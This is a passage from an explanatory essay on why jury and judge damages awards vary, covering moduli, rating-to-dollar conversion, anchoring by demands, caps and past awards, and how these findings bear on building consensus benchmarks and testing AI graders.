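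A real jury decides only one case, so when it orders a firm to pay $3 million, nobody can tell whether it found the firm's conduct unusually bad or simply tends to award large sums. If one jury heard all 28 cases, its private modulus would do little harm, because everyone could see which cases it took more seriously.

A modulus helps only if it is close enough to the cases being judged. Sunstein and colleagues imagine telling jurors that $0 stands for acceptable conduct and $200 for a reckless act that did almost no harm. Jurors facing a firm that had badly burned a child would probably have no better idea how much to award.

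The problem also arises outside courts. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that jurors and people surveyed about what they would pay for public goods are both expressing an attitude in dollars, not reporting an economic preference, and that the dollar answers vary much more than other measures of the same attitude. If they are right, answers to a question such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost should vary more when people give a dollar amount than when they use a short scale.

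Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, restates the argument in terms of noise. He writes that a group that rates a defendant's misconduct a four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. He attributes much of this variation to arbitrary moduli and thinks the same probably holds for damages other than punitive ones. He reports no systematic difference between the dollar awards of men and women, but the 1997 paper found that women set higher awards when measured on a logarithmic scale. Women in that experiment also rated the conduct about half a point more outrageous than men did, although both ranked the cases in nearly the same order.

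### Turning ratings into money

If people agree about punishment but disagree when they convert their judgments into dollars, a court could do the conversion instead. Sunstein and colleagues propose that jurors rate the conduct and that a fixed function convert the rating into an award.

They tried this on their own data. Following Stevens, they used a power function, in which the award is a constant times the rating raised to some power. They fitted one curve for medium-sized firms and another for large ones, each linking a case's average punishment rating to the community's median award. In an invented example, the award is $8,000 times the cube of the rating, so a rating of 2 becomes $64,000 and a rating of 5 becomes $1 million. A jury that gave 4.5 instead of 5 would award $729,000. Small disagreements about the rating still change the award a lot, but jurors no longer disagree about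 how to convert a rating into dollars.

For each version of each case, the researchers then drew 100 dollar juries and 100 punishment juries and measured how far their awards fell from the community's median. The punishment juries' converted ratings had a smaller root mean squared error than the dollar juries' awards in 25 of the 28 versions. In the typical version, the dollar juries' error was 2.18 times as large. For Joan's case with a medium-sized firm and serious harm, the error was $913,481 for the dollar juries and $402,414 for the converted ratings.

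These figures probably overstate the improvement a little, because the researchers tested the curves on the same cases they had used to fit them. Each curve is simple and was fitted to 14 versions, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but a stricter test would use the curves to predict new cases.

Accuracy here means only closeness to a reference answer, the median award from people who had no modulus. If everyone in the dollar group had doubled their figures, the fitted function would have doubled every award, and its relative error would have been the same. The procedure recovers the community's average exchange rate between punishment and money, but it doesn't show whether that rate is a good one.

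Somebody therefore has to choose the function, and Sunstein and colleagues consider two ways to do it. A large survey of the public could supply the function, which would let the community determine the whole award, but they doubt that ordinary people know how a given sum affects a large company. Alternatively, experts could work out what various awards would do to firms and set the function accordingly. The public would still decide how much punishment is deserved, and the experts would convert that judgment into money.

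Either way, the function provides Justice Devine's missing dollar value for a unit of suffering. Jurors can supply the units, but the value of a unit is a policy decision. Using a function also raises practical questions, such as whether race and sex discrimination need separate functions and how often to update them (the paper suggests every five years). Jurors who learned the function might also pick whichever rating produced the sum they wanted.

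Sunstein and colleagues think it may be even better for jurors to rank the case among about ten sample cases, because people agreed more on order than on ratings. But whoever picks the samples then influences the awards, since an ordinary case would look mild in a set full of atrocities. Sunstein and colleagues ultimately call the public's function "intriguing, but probably too complex and novel" and prefer, in principle, a schedule of penalties drawn up by specialists.

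### How far to trust the experiment

Participants read a brief narrative of the case, heard no lawyers and did not discuss it with anyone. Sunstein and colleagues concede that lawyers' arguments could either widen or narrow the differences. Real jurors also hear how much the plaintiff wants. The median of 12 private answers stood in for a jury's verdict, but Sunstein reports that in later experiments with deliberating juries, the median was a poor substitute.

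All ten cases concerned injured customers, and all the dollar awards were for punitive damages. Sunstein and colleagues extend the argument to pain and suffering, saying that jurors "perhaps" judge harm predictably before they turn it into money. That is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

Exxon paid for the study. The authors disclose this and state that the company is not responsible for their analysis or conclusions, but Exxon had an obvious interest in evidence that juries are erratic. The Supreme Court later cut the punitive award against Exxon over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from $2.5 billion to $500 million, partly out of concern about unpredictable juries (Wells, Eisenberg and Heise, *Variability in Punitive Damages*, 2010).

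Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed a book of some twenty experiments by Sunstein, Schkade and others. He did not let the company's sponsorship prejudice him against the book, and he accepted that the flaws it finds in jurors' decisions seem real. But he thought the book presented its results "tendentiously", and he wanted more detail about the written cases and more data on real awards. He also objected that it judges juries by whether they deter efficiently and ignores retribution. This objection fits the 1997 paper less well, because that paper says the best reason to keep juries is to learn what punishment the community thinks is deserved.

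Feigenson also finds it hard to tell what standard the authors use when they call awards highly variable. He has a point, because there is no theory of how high a correlation between juries should be. But comparing the two scales doesn't require such a standard. People from the same population judged the same cases, and their agreement was .42 on the money scale and .89 on the other.

### Scoring order and level separately

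The experiment suggests scoring the order of an AI system's awards separately from their level. Suppose a benchmark has reference answers for three injuries, and two systems reply as follows.

| | Mild injury | Moderate injury | Severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| System A | $200,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| System B | $200,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |

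If the benchmark averages the gaps in dollars, System A is off by about $233,000 and System B by $200,000, so B scores better. But B gives the least money to the person with the worst injury, while A's awards are all exactly double the reference and so in the right proportions.

Dividing each answer by its reference separates errors in overall level from errors in the relative values of the injuries. A's ratios are 2, 2 and 2, so its only error is that every answer is twice the reference. B's ratios are 2, 2 and ¼, which have a geometric mean of 1, so its overall level is right and its only error is in the relative values.

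Without ground truth, the score for order is more likely to be meaningful than the score for level. People who disagreed wildly about dollar amounts ranked the cases in nearly the same order, and that order doesn't depend on what a unit of suffering is worth. Their agreement could still reflect a shared prejudice. The score for level measures only how far a system is from a convention that the benchmark's makers chose, such as past awards or a published guideline.

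A tester could also ask a system for a rating from 0 to 6 in some conversations and a dollar amount in others. If the ratings stay the same across conversations but the dollar amounts vary, the problem is in converting ratings to dollars, and a modulus might fix it.

Some evidence on moduli for AI systems comes from a different task. Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave such graders 1,753 questions with four candidate answers each. The grader scored every answer from 1 to 10, and was correct on a question if it gave the best answer a higher score than the other three. In one condition, the prompt also included an answer to another question with its score, as a kind of modulus.

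With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the grader, accuracy was 71.7% without an example and one or two percentage points higher with one. An example from an unrelated category helped about as much as one from the same category, which suggests the example clarified the scale rather than the subject. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding an example raised it to 81.7% at most.

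A modulus might still help with damages, despite this result. A scale from 1 to 10 already has a top, so the graders needed a modulus less than jurors do. The test also measured only the order of the scores, so an example that raised all four by one point would not have changed which answer won. Averaging can remove the scatter in one system's answers, but not the effect of its own way of converting judgments into numbers, since a system that always gives large numbers will have a large average.

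*Soppia* (Araujo, 2025) converts ratings into compensation. It is a set of instructions, written by a Brazilian labour judge, that leads a language model through the 12 criteria in Brazil's labour code for damages without a market price. The model scores each criterion from 1 to 5, with higher scores for whatever makes the harm worse, and multiplies each score by a fixed weight, such as 2.5 for the chance of recovery, 1.5 for the intensity of suffering and 0.5 for publicity. The total, from 14.6 to 73, places the case in one of four bands from mild to very severe. Each band has a range of compensation, and the total's position within the band determines which part of the range applies.

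Araujo writes that Soppia shows judicial noise can be reduced significantly, but the paper reports no test of this. The evidence is Araujo's own account of using Soppia in court and finding it helpful for organising a decision. A simple test would be to run the same case files several times, with and without the criteria, and compare the spread of the awards.

Even if the spread turned out to be small, someone would still have to choose the weights and the ranges. Araujo set the weights from experience on the bench and invites lawyers to argue for different ones. The ranges can be multiples of the victim's salary or of the minimum wage. If they are based on salary, two workers with different salaries who lost an eye in the same accident and received the same score would get different sums for the same suffering.

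## How suggested figures and past awards move judgments

Jurors in real trials often hear a figure before choosing their own, because the injured person's lawyer asks for a specific amount. That figure can act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. The typical answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026).

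A simple measure of anchoring is the change in the average answer divided by the change in the suggested figure. For the wheel, that is 20 divided by 55, or 0.36. A value of 0 means the figure made no difference, and 1 means answers rose by as much as the figure did.

Here is an example for damages, with invented numbers. Two groups of mock jurors read about the same lost eye. One group hears the lawyer ask for $400,000 and awards $350,000 on average. The other hears a demand for $1.4 million and awards $600,000. The demands differ by $1 million and the awards by $250,000, so the measure is 0.25. If it is the same for all demands, each extra $100,000 that the lawyer asks for brings the client another $25,000. One can then also work out *j*, the average award without any demand:

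award = *j* + 0.25 × (demand − *j*)

Either group's numbers give a *j* of about $333,000. If only one group saw a figure, a researcher can calculate the measure by dividing the change in the award by the difference between the figure and the award made without it.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, review several explanations of why a suggested figure, or anchor, moves people's judgments. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and don't adjust far enough. Other psychologists think that an anchor brings matching examples to mind, so that an absurdly high price for a textbook makes people think of expensive textbooks.

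The most useful explanation of how suggested figures affect damages awards comes from Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon. They found that people gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds if they had just estimated a raccoon's. But estimating the raccoon's weight didn't change their estimates of the giraffe's height, or of how many grand pianos would balance it. The raccoon seems to have shifted their sense of a pound without changing their idea of a giraffe, as if it had served as a temporary modulus, or reference point for the scale. If damages work this way, a lawyer's demand should change a juror's dollar award but not the juror's rating of the injury on a scale from 0 to 6.

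### Demands, units and caps

In a 1996 experiment, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein gave people a personal injury case and varied how much the injured person's lawyer requested, up to $1 billion. Rachlinski and colleagues report that awards kept rising with the request, even at ridiculous amounts. The simple measure, which divides the change in the award by the change in the request, works badly over such a wide range. If raising the request from $5 million to $1 billion added $100,000 to the average award (an invented figure), the measure would be only about 0.0001, even though claimants would receive $100,000 more on average.

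Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016) write in *Countering the Plaintiffs Anchor* that numerous studies have found that the amount a lawyer demands strongly affects awards, whatever the strength of the evidence. The effect may be weaker in real trials. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research by Shari Diamond and others, who studied videotapes of real jury deliberations and concluded that the dangers "appear to be overstated". Mock jurors who have read a page about a stranger have little to go on besides the demand, unlike real jurors, who hear days of evidence and deliberate together.

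The unit in which a demand is stated can also affect the award. In an experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, a lawyer sought compensation for a person's two years of pain. The lawyer asked some mock jurors for $175,000, others for $10 an hour and others for $7,300 a month, which all come to about the same total. The monthly request produced lower awards than the other two, perhaps because $10 an hour sounds like a poor wage and $7,300 a month like a good salary. Units can affect judges in a similar way. When Rachlinski and colleagues asked American judges to sentence the same killer, those who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average and those who answered in months gave the equivalent of 5.5 years. Tests of AI systems on such questions should therefore use the same unit throughout or vary it on purpose.

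Figures also move judges' damages awards. In one experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured man. Half first ruled on a hopeless motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all denied the motion, but they then awarded less than the other judges. In another experiment, administrative law judges assessed the mental anguish of a woman whose supervisor had racially abused and then fired her. She mentioned a similar case on a "court TV show", and half the judges also read how much the person on the show had won.

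Their newer experiments were about caps, which are legal limits on damages. Canada's Supreme Court capped awards for non-economic loss at $100,000 in 1978 and tied the limit to inflation. Rachlinski and colleagues gave 115 Canadian trial judges the case of a 31-year-old programmer with lasting headaches, a stiff neck and a sometimes numb hand after a road accident. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000, far below the cap, and reminded half the judges of the cap's current value. They also gave the case to 65 newly elected judges in New York and told half of them that a cap of $750,000 applied.

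| Judges and the figure they saw | Figure | Award without it | Award with it | Anchoring measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrate judges, minimum for federal court | $75,000 | $1,249,000 | $882,000 | 0.31 |
| Administrative law judges, award on TV | $415,300 | $6,250 | $50,000 | 0.11 |
| Canadian judges, cap raised by the defendant | $332,236 | $45,000 | $100,000 | 0.19 |
| Canadian judges, cap raised by the claimant | $342,535 | $87,500 | $97,500 | 0.04 |
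| Canadian judges, cap without a speaker | $367,160 | $55,000 | $60,000 | 0.02 |
| New York judges, cap | $750,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 0.23 |

(The awards are averages in the first row and medians in the others, and the last column follows from the rest.)

The television award has one of the lower scores in the table, but it multiplied the typical award by eight. On a logarithmic scale, it moved the typical award halfway to the suggested figure, while the $75,000 threshold moved it only about an eighth of the way. The logarithmic score describes the effect better when awards start far below the suggested figure.

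In these experiments, caps meant to hold awards down raised them instead. None of the New York judges awarded more than $750,000, so the cap never had to limit an award. Across all the Canadian judges, the reminder raised the median from $57,500 to $85,000, mostly because of the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that these judges may have read the reminder as a sign that the defendant feared a large award. That is possible, but each version went to different judges in a different year. The judges who saw no cap had medians ranging from $45,000 to $87,500 across the three years, and there were only 14 to 19 of them each time. These groups are too small to show much about whether the effect depends on who mentions the cap.

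### Bavli and Mozer's trial of past awards

If figures move awards so easily, a court could supply a helpful one. Michael Saks and others tested this in 1997 by giving groups of mock jurors different information: the average award in similar cases, the range that contained 80% of those awards, both, four example awards, or a cap. According to Bavli and Mozer, the range, the range with the average, and the examples all made awards less variable and hardly changed their size. The cap did poorly and sometimes made awards both larger and more variable.

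Saks and the others used pilot studies to match their past awards to the case. A real court might choose past awards that don't match the case, and critics fear that jurors would then follow them. Bavli and Mozer therefore gave some people past awards that were deliberately wrong for the case.

The participants were about 5,500 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and paid 20 to 30 cents each. Each read a one-paragraph case and a jury instruction. In one case, a company had dumped industrial waste in a river and given Emma, a 29-year-old mother, a cancer that would probably kill her within six months. Participants decided her award for pain and suffering. In the other, a carmaker had concealed an airbag defect that left a driver named Andrew with a severe brain injury, and participants decided the punitive damages.

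One group for each case saw no past awards. For the rest, the judge added that juries in similar cases had awarded certain sums, and that participants could use this information or ignore it. Bavli and Mozer varied three things:

- the form, which was an average, a range or a list of five awards
- the match, which was good or bad
- the scatter of the past awards, which was narrow or wide

An average doesn't show scatter, so that kind of guidance had only two versions, while the other two kinds had four each. This made ten versions for each of the two cases. Adding the two groups that saw no guidance gave 22 conditions of roughly 245 people each.

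To choose the figures, Bavli and Mozer first ran a pilot study with 400 people who saw no past awards. The median award for Emma was $2 million, so they centred the well-matched figures there and the badly matched ones at $1 million. For Andrew, the bad match was more extreme, at $100,000 instead of $1 million. A second part of the trial, with about 2,500 new participants, used only lists and made the badly matched awards about three times too high. These are the lists for Emma's case:

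| | Narrow scatter | Wide scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Main part, good match | $1.12m, $2m, $2m, $3m, $4.7m | $200,000, $500,000, $2m, $10m, $15m |
| Main part, too low | $560,000, $1m, $1m, $1.5m, $2.35m | $100,000, $250,000, $1m, $5m, $7.5m |
| Second part, good match | $1.2m, $1.7m, $2m, $2.4m, $2.9m | $120,000, $1.2m, $2m, $2.8m, $3.9m |
| Second part, too high | $3.6m, $5.1m, $6m, $7.2m, $8.7m | $360,000, $3.6m, $6m, $8.4m, $11.7m |

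In the main part, past awards reduced the mean squared error in every condition, including those with a bad match. They also reduced it in the second part, though in two comparisons the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. A smaller error here means that jurors' awards were closer to the typical award of people who saw no guidance.

The size of the errors people made without guidance helps to explain why even bad guidance reduced error so much. In Emma's case, the group without guidance had a mean squared error of 492 trillion (in squared dollars), which is a root mean squared error of about $22 million. Ten of the 244 people in that group awarded more than $100 million, and Bavli and Mozer counted each of these awards as exactly $100 million. If the target is $2 million, those ten awards account for about 80% of the group's squared error. If everyone had instead copied the wrong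 figure of $1 million, each would have missed the target by $1 million, and the mean squared error would have been only 1 trillion.

Past awards made enormous sums much rarer. The share of awards above $100 million in Emma's case fell from 4.1% to 1.3%, and the share above $50 million in Andrew's fell from 5.2% to 0.9%. But a real judge would cut a $100 million award for pain and suffering anyway, so squared error overstates the benefit of preventing one.

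Bavli and Mozer checked for this by capping the recorded awards at $10 million in Emma's case and $5 million in Andrew's. Guidance with a narrow spread still reduced the error, whether it matched the case well or badly. It also reduced the average absolute error. The benefit therefore doesn't depend only on a few extreme awards, though they make it look much larger.

The effect on ordinary disagreement was more mixed. Bavli and Mozer measured spread as the width of the middle half of the awards, which a few huge sums can't affect. Guidance reduced the spread overall in Andrew's case but increased it in several comparisons in Emma's. The widely scattered past awards shown for her case ran up to $15 million, while three-quarters of the people without guidance had awarded $5 million or less. With well-matched guidance, the middle half of the awards was $8 million wider when the past awards were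 widely scattered than when they were close together. In the second part, where even the wide lists were fairly narrow, the spread fell in every comparison. Jurors are apparently influenced by the spread of past awards as well as their general level, so a court that wants consistent awards shouldn't show jurors very inconsistent ones.

As the critics feared, badly matched figures moved awards toward them, down in the main part and up in the second. The effect was stronger when the figures were close together, which made the error worse. Giving more weight to figures that are close together would be sensible if they were right, because five juries that nearly agree are better evidence than five that don't. Well-matched figures left the median award unchanged but raised the average of the logarithms in Emma's case, possibly because the top of a list acts as a separate anchor.

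People who saw past awards were also more likely to give an optional explanation of their own award (78% versus 72%). Bavli and Mozer think seeing past awards may have made people more thoughtful, but it may just have given them something to write about.

The participants decided alone, after reading a paragraph. Bavli and Mozer expect the results to hold for juries, but they cite an experiment by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman in which discussion made awards more extreme. In 27% of the juries that awarded any money, the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. Guidance might restrain such juries, or one juror might use the top figure on the list to persuade the rest.

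### When a figure is information

A figure can be a useful reference point if it carries information about the case, but otherwise it contaminates the judgment. One check is whether the figure would have been different if the injury had been different. A dice roll fails this test, yet in one experiment, German judges who rolled dice before sentencing a robber gave longer sentences after higher rolls. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that this was the only earlier experiment on judges with an obviously irrelevant figure. In the others, judges could have thought the number was informative.

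A good judge should let an informative figure have some influence, and simple statistics shows how much. Suppose that a juror's own estimate typically misses the target by $200,000 and a guide figure typically misses it by $100,000, and that the two errors are independent and average out to zero. The combination with the smallest mean squared error gives the guide a weight of

200² / (200² + 100²) = 0.8

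The ideal value of the anchoring measure is then 0.8. If the guide typically missed by $400,000 instead, the ideal would be 0.2, and for a figure generated by dice it would be 0. A tester who measures 0.25 therefore can't tell whether the pull is too strong or too weak without some idea of how accurate the figure is, which is hard to estimate when nobody can observe the target.

Past awards for comparable injuries give jurors useful information about a case if they are selected by the facts of the injury. They also show jurors roughly how much courts award, which helps because jurors otherwise lack a shared reference amount, or modulus. But if a lawyer hand-picks the three largest verdicts for a lost eye, the jury learns mainly what the lawyer wants. Bavli and Mozer would have the court choose the final set from cases that both sides and the court have identified.

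England's Judicial College guidelines also pass, since the bracket for an eye injury differs from the bracket for a finger injury. Judge Richard Posner, whom Bavli and Mozer quote, wanted American judges and jurors to hear about awards in similar cases, "as is done routinely in England". But a bracket doesn't account for what is unusual in one claimant's life. The guidelines belong in a test of whether an AI system can apply English practice to a new claimant, but in a test of the system's own sense of fairness, they would supply most of the answer.

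A lawyer's demand is harder to classify. Lawyers presumably ask for more when an injury is worse, so a demand carries some information about severity. But jurors have already seen the evidence of severity, and the rest of the demand reflects what the lawyer hopes to get. If one law firm would ask for $400,000 and another for $1.4 million in the same case, a juror can learn nothing about the injury from the gap, so any effect the gap has on the award is contamination.

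A cap is the same for a stiff neck as for paralysis, so it carries no information about a particular injury. One could still defend the New York judges on the grounds that a cap marks the top of the scale and they placed the programmer a third of the way up. The mock-jury experiment in *From Meaning to Money* gives this argument some support, since meaningful reference numbers helped people choose sums that fitted their sense of the injury. But a cap need not reflect anyone's view of fair compensation for the worst injury, since legislators may have set it to keep insurance cheap.

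### Earlier scores and AI graders

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether language models that grade written answers are open to the same influence. Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. The texts were of moderate to good quality and included summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, they also read that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

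Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they were shown an earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but almost nothing for two of the three Llama models. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. Part of the effect may come from the attempt number and the word "revision", which were shown with the score. The earlier scores were random, but nothing in the models' input indicated this. A human grader who heard that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably read it more critically.

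Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. They told the model to work through the criteria step by step in one, and warned it to disregard earlier scores in the other.

| Added instruction | Score without an earlier score | Score with one | Shift | Change per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Work step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
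| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The last column is the anchoring measure. With the warning it is practically zero, but seeing any earlier score still lowered the summary's score by almost half a point. Comparing only high and low anchors would have missed this drop, so a test of anchoring also needs a condition with no earlier score.

The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted real business messages into three categories and was scored against human labels. On 219 messages, showing the model a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the wrong label. When the model was asked to reason step by step instead, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by about five points. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either instruction in general. The surest remedy is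 to leave out the earlier score when possible.

None of this shows how far a lawyer's demand would move a model's award for a lost eye, because dollar awards have no upper limit, unlike ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. A tester could measure the effect directly and inexpensively by giving a system the same case file many times, with no demand, a demand of $400,000 or a demand of $1.4 million, and asking for a dollar award in some conversations and a severity rating in others. The tester would set the demand at random, so it would carry no information about the injury. Telling the system this in some conversations would show whether it had been treating the demand as evidence.

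### Verdicts that already contain an anchor

If the reference answer comes from a jury that heard the lawyer's demand, removing the demand from the case file doesn't remove its effect on the score. In the invented example, jurors would have awarded $333,000 for the eye without a demand, but they awarded $600,000 after a lawyer asked for $1.4 million. A benchmark built from verdicts would use $600,000 as the reference answer. A system that answered $333,000 would be scored as $267,000 too low, even though the same jurors would have awarded that amount without the demand.

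If every lawyer inflated awards by the same proportion, the reference answers would be too high but still in the right order, so a tester could still score the order of a system's awards. But some lawyers ask for far more than others. Suppose that jurors would award $250,000 for a milder injury without a demand, and that this claimant's lawyer asks for $1.4 million. With the same measure of 0.25, the verdict is $537,500. The claimant who lost an eye, but whose lawyer asked for only $400,000, gets $350,000. The benchmark now ranks the milder injury above the lost eye, so a system that ranks them correctly loses points.

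Law firms are also getting better at raising awards. Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI ‘Revolution’ Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) reports that a growing number of injury firms try out their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people, at less than $60 a person, and use AI to analyse both sides' arguments. They test different versions of a case until they find the strongest. In an example from *JuryBall*, a 2024 book by three trial lawyers who promote the method, a victim of child sexual abuse was offered $15 million to settle. The mock juries indicated that even a poor result at trial would be at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million.

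Most of the people Insurance Journal quotes work for insurers or defend them, and the lawyers behind *JuryBall* have a method to sell, so both sides have reason to exaggerate how well it works. The article also describes firms testing arguments rather than the demanded figure, although the same mock juries could easily test that too. The method can also fail. In a Massachusetts brain-injury case, the claimant's lawyers used such software to study potential jurors, and the jury awarded less than a tenth of what they had asked for. But if the method works even moderately well, reference answers taken from this year's verdicts will be higher than those from ten years ago, even if people's views of what an eye is worth haven't changed.

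A benchmark's makers could try to remove the lawyer's influence by recording each demand and solving for *j*. The result depends heavily on the anchoring measure, which they would have to estimate from experiments. For the verdict of $600,000, a measure of 0.25 gives $333,000, but 0.2 gives $400,000 and 0.3 gives $257,000. It would be safer to collect new judgments from people who read the file without seeing a demand, but unless they were given a modulus, their answers would probably vary about as much as the dollar awards in the Texas experiment.

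## Benchmarks built on consensus

The makers of a consensus benchmark collect fresh judgments and treat what people think as the reference answer. The usual construction has four steps:

1. They decide whose judgment counts and draw a sample, for example 200 adults who could serve on a jury.
2. Each person reads the same case file alone, without a lawyer's demand, and names a sum.
3. The makers combine the 200 sums into one reference answer, usually the mean or the median.
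4. They give an AI system the same file and score it by how far its answer is from the reference.

People have to work alone in the second step because combining their answers partly cancels the errors they make separately, but not an error that one confident person talks the others into.

### Mean, median or the whole distribution

Suppose five people value the lost eye at $200,000, $300,000, $400,000, $600,000 and $5 million. The median is $400,000 and the mean is $1.3 million. If one system answers $400,000 and another answers $1.2 million, the first is more accurate when measured against the median, but the second is more accurate when measured against the mean.

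Both calculations are valid. The median minimizes the total distance to the five answers and the mean minimizes the total squared distance, so the choice depends on how much influence one very large answer should have. The median would still be $400,000 if the fifth person had said $700,000 or $50 million. That helps if this person simply tends to name large sums, but it discards useful information if they alone noticed that the man's other eye was failing too. The geometric mean, which averages logarithms, is a compromise, at about $591,000 here.

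A tester can also keep all the answers and check whether a system reproduces their distribution. If 60 of 100 people think an insurer's offer is unfair, a system that calls it unfair in every conversation matches the majority, but to match the distribution it would have to call the offer unfair in only 60% of them. A lawyer who wants to know how a jury pool might react needs the distribution. But an injured man who asks about his offer gets a single reply, and he gains nothing from a system that in effect gives him a random stranger's opinion.

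### How noise in the reference limits the score

If the reference answers are noisy, even a perfect system gets a mediocre score. The dollar verdicts of the simulated 12-person juries in Texas had a reliability of only .42. A system that always gave exactly the award that the whole population would settle on would therefore correlate with them at only about √.42, or .65. In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the reference) × √(reliability of the system)

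If a system gives the same answers every time and correlates with this reference at .52, its correlation with the population's view is probably about .80. This correction removes noise but not shared bias.

A larger sample helps more. With 30 people on each simulated jury, the reliability rose to .80, which lifts the ceiling for a perfect system from .65 to .89. This is a bigger improvement than the standard formula predicts. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average when the number of judges grows by a factor of *k*:

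new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *k* = 30/12 = 2.5 and *r* = .42, the result is about .64.

The formula assumes that chance variance shrinks in proportion to the number of people, as it does for averages. That would have reduced it by a factor of 2.5, but the rise from .42 to .80 required a reduction of about 5.5 relative to the differences between cases. The simulated verdicts were medians of very skewed answers, and the chance variance of such medians can shrink faster. Suppose that 30% of people would award $50 million and everyone else would award $1 million. A group's median is far off only if at least half of the group belongs to the 30%. That happens in about 12% of groups of 12 but in fewer than 2% of groups of 30, so the risk falls by a factor of seven.

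Reliable references are fairly cheap. If 12 people give a reliability of .42, the formula implies that reaching .95 takes about 315 people per case. If 30 people give .80, it takes about 143. Bavli and Mozer paid at most 30 cents per judgment, and at that rate even 315 people would cost less than $100 per case.

### Whether discussion improves the reference

Real jurors talk to each other, which might make their verdicts less erratic, as a larger sample would. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* with 3,048 people from Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury considered one of 15 injury cases. The jurors watched a video of an actor reading the case, read it themselves, and wrote down a private judgment. They then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict.

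Each jury tried to agree on punitive damages in dollars and, separately, on a punishment rating from 0 to 8. Every case involved a firm of similar size and $200,000 in compensation. The main results cover the 401 juries that agreed on both.

| Cases (average of five) | Private award | Jury award | Private rating | Jury rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest awards | $750,000 | $3,700,000 | 5.06 | 5.36 |
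| Middle | $380,000 | $800,000 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Lowest awards | $25,000 | $30,000 | 1.84 | 1.54 |

(The awards are medians for each case and the ratings are means.)

Discussion pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, whether harsh or lenient, which psychologists call group polarization. The ratings moved only about 0.3 points at either end. But on a dollar scale with no upper limit, the same discussions multiplied the highest awards by five. In the worst case, where a container of molten sulphur failed and injured a seaman, the median award rose from $1.5 million to $10 million.

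The correlation between sets of these juries was .69 for punishment but only .24 for dollars. As with the Texas juries, the correlation itself estimates the share of variance that comes from differences between the cases, so for dollar awards the share should be 24%, which is still poor. Schkade and colleagues square the correlation and conclude that the share is just 6%, which is too low.

It is also tempting to compare .24 with the .42 from Texas and conclude that talking made awards less predictable. But the Texas juries had twice as many members. For juries of six, the Spearman-Brown formula turns .42 into .27, so the juries that talked did about as well on dollars as the formula predicts for juries that don't. (This is a rough comparison, since the cases weren't all the same and the formula fits medians badly.)

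Schkade and colleagues conclude that juries are more erratic than individuals. The jury awards had a standard deviation of $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of the same jurors' private awards. Roselle Wissler, Allen Hart and Michael Saks, who also study damages, reply that groups vary less than individuals on any one case. Both claims can be true, because the reply compares groups with single people, while Schkade and colleagues compared each verdict with the median of six private awards, which already removes much of the individual variation.

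The Phoenix figures support the reply if one measures spread in ratios. For a disabled man injured by a faulty wheelchair lift, the middle 80% of private awards ran from $2,000 to $3 million, a 1,500-fold range. The middle 80% of jury awards ran from $250,000 to $5 million, a 20-fold range. The juries' ratio was smaller in all seven cases where both ratios can be calculated. In dollars, the juries' range was wider because their awards were so much higher.

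Schkade and colleagues found that the spread of awards grows with their average, and that this relationship is nearly the same for individuals and juries. They infer that the extra variance in jury awards comes mainly from the awards being higher, not from erratic discussions.

For a benchmark, it would be hard to justify paying for discussion on this evidence.

Grouping 3,048 people into juries reduces 3,048 independent answers to at most 509 verdicts. The verdicts are also several times higher on average than the individual answers, and nobody knows whether they are fairer. Schkade and colleagues accept that without a theory of what awards should be, they can't rule out that discussion made people wiser. Discussion might at least help people notice facts they had missed. One compromise is to have people answer alone, read one another's reasons, and answer alone again.

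### Looking beyond the majority view

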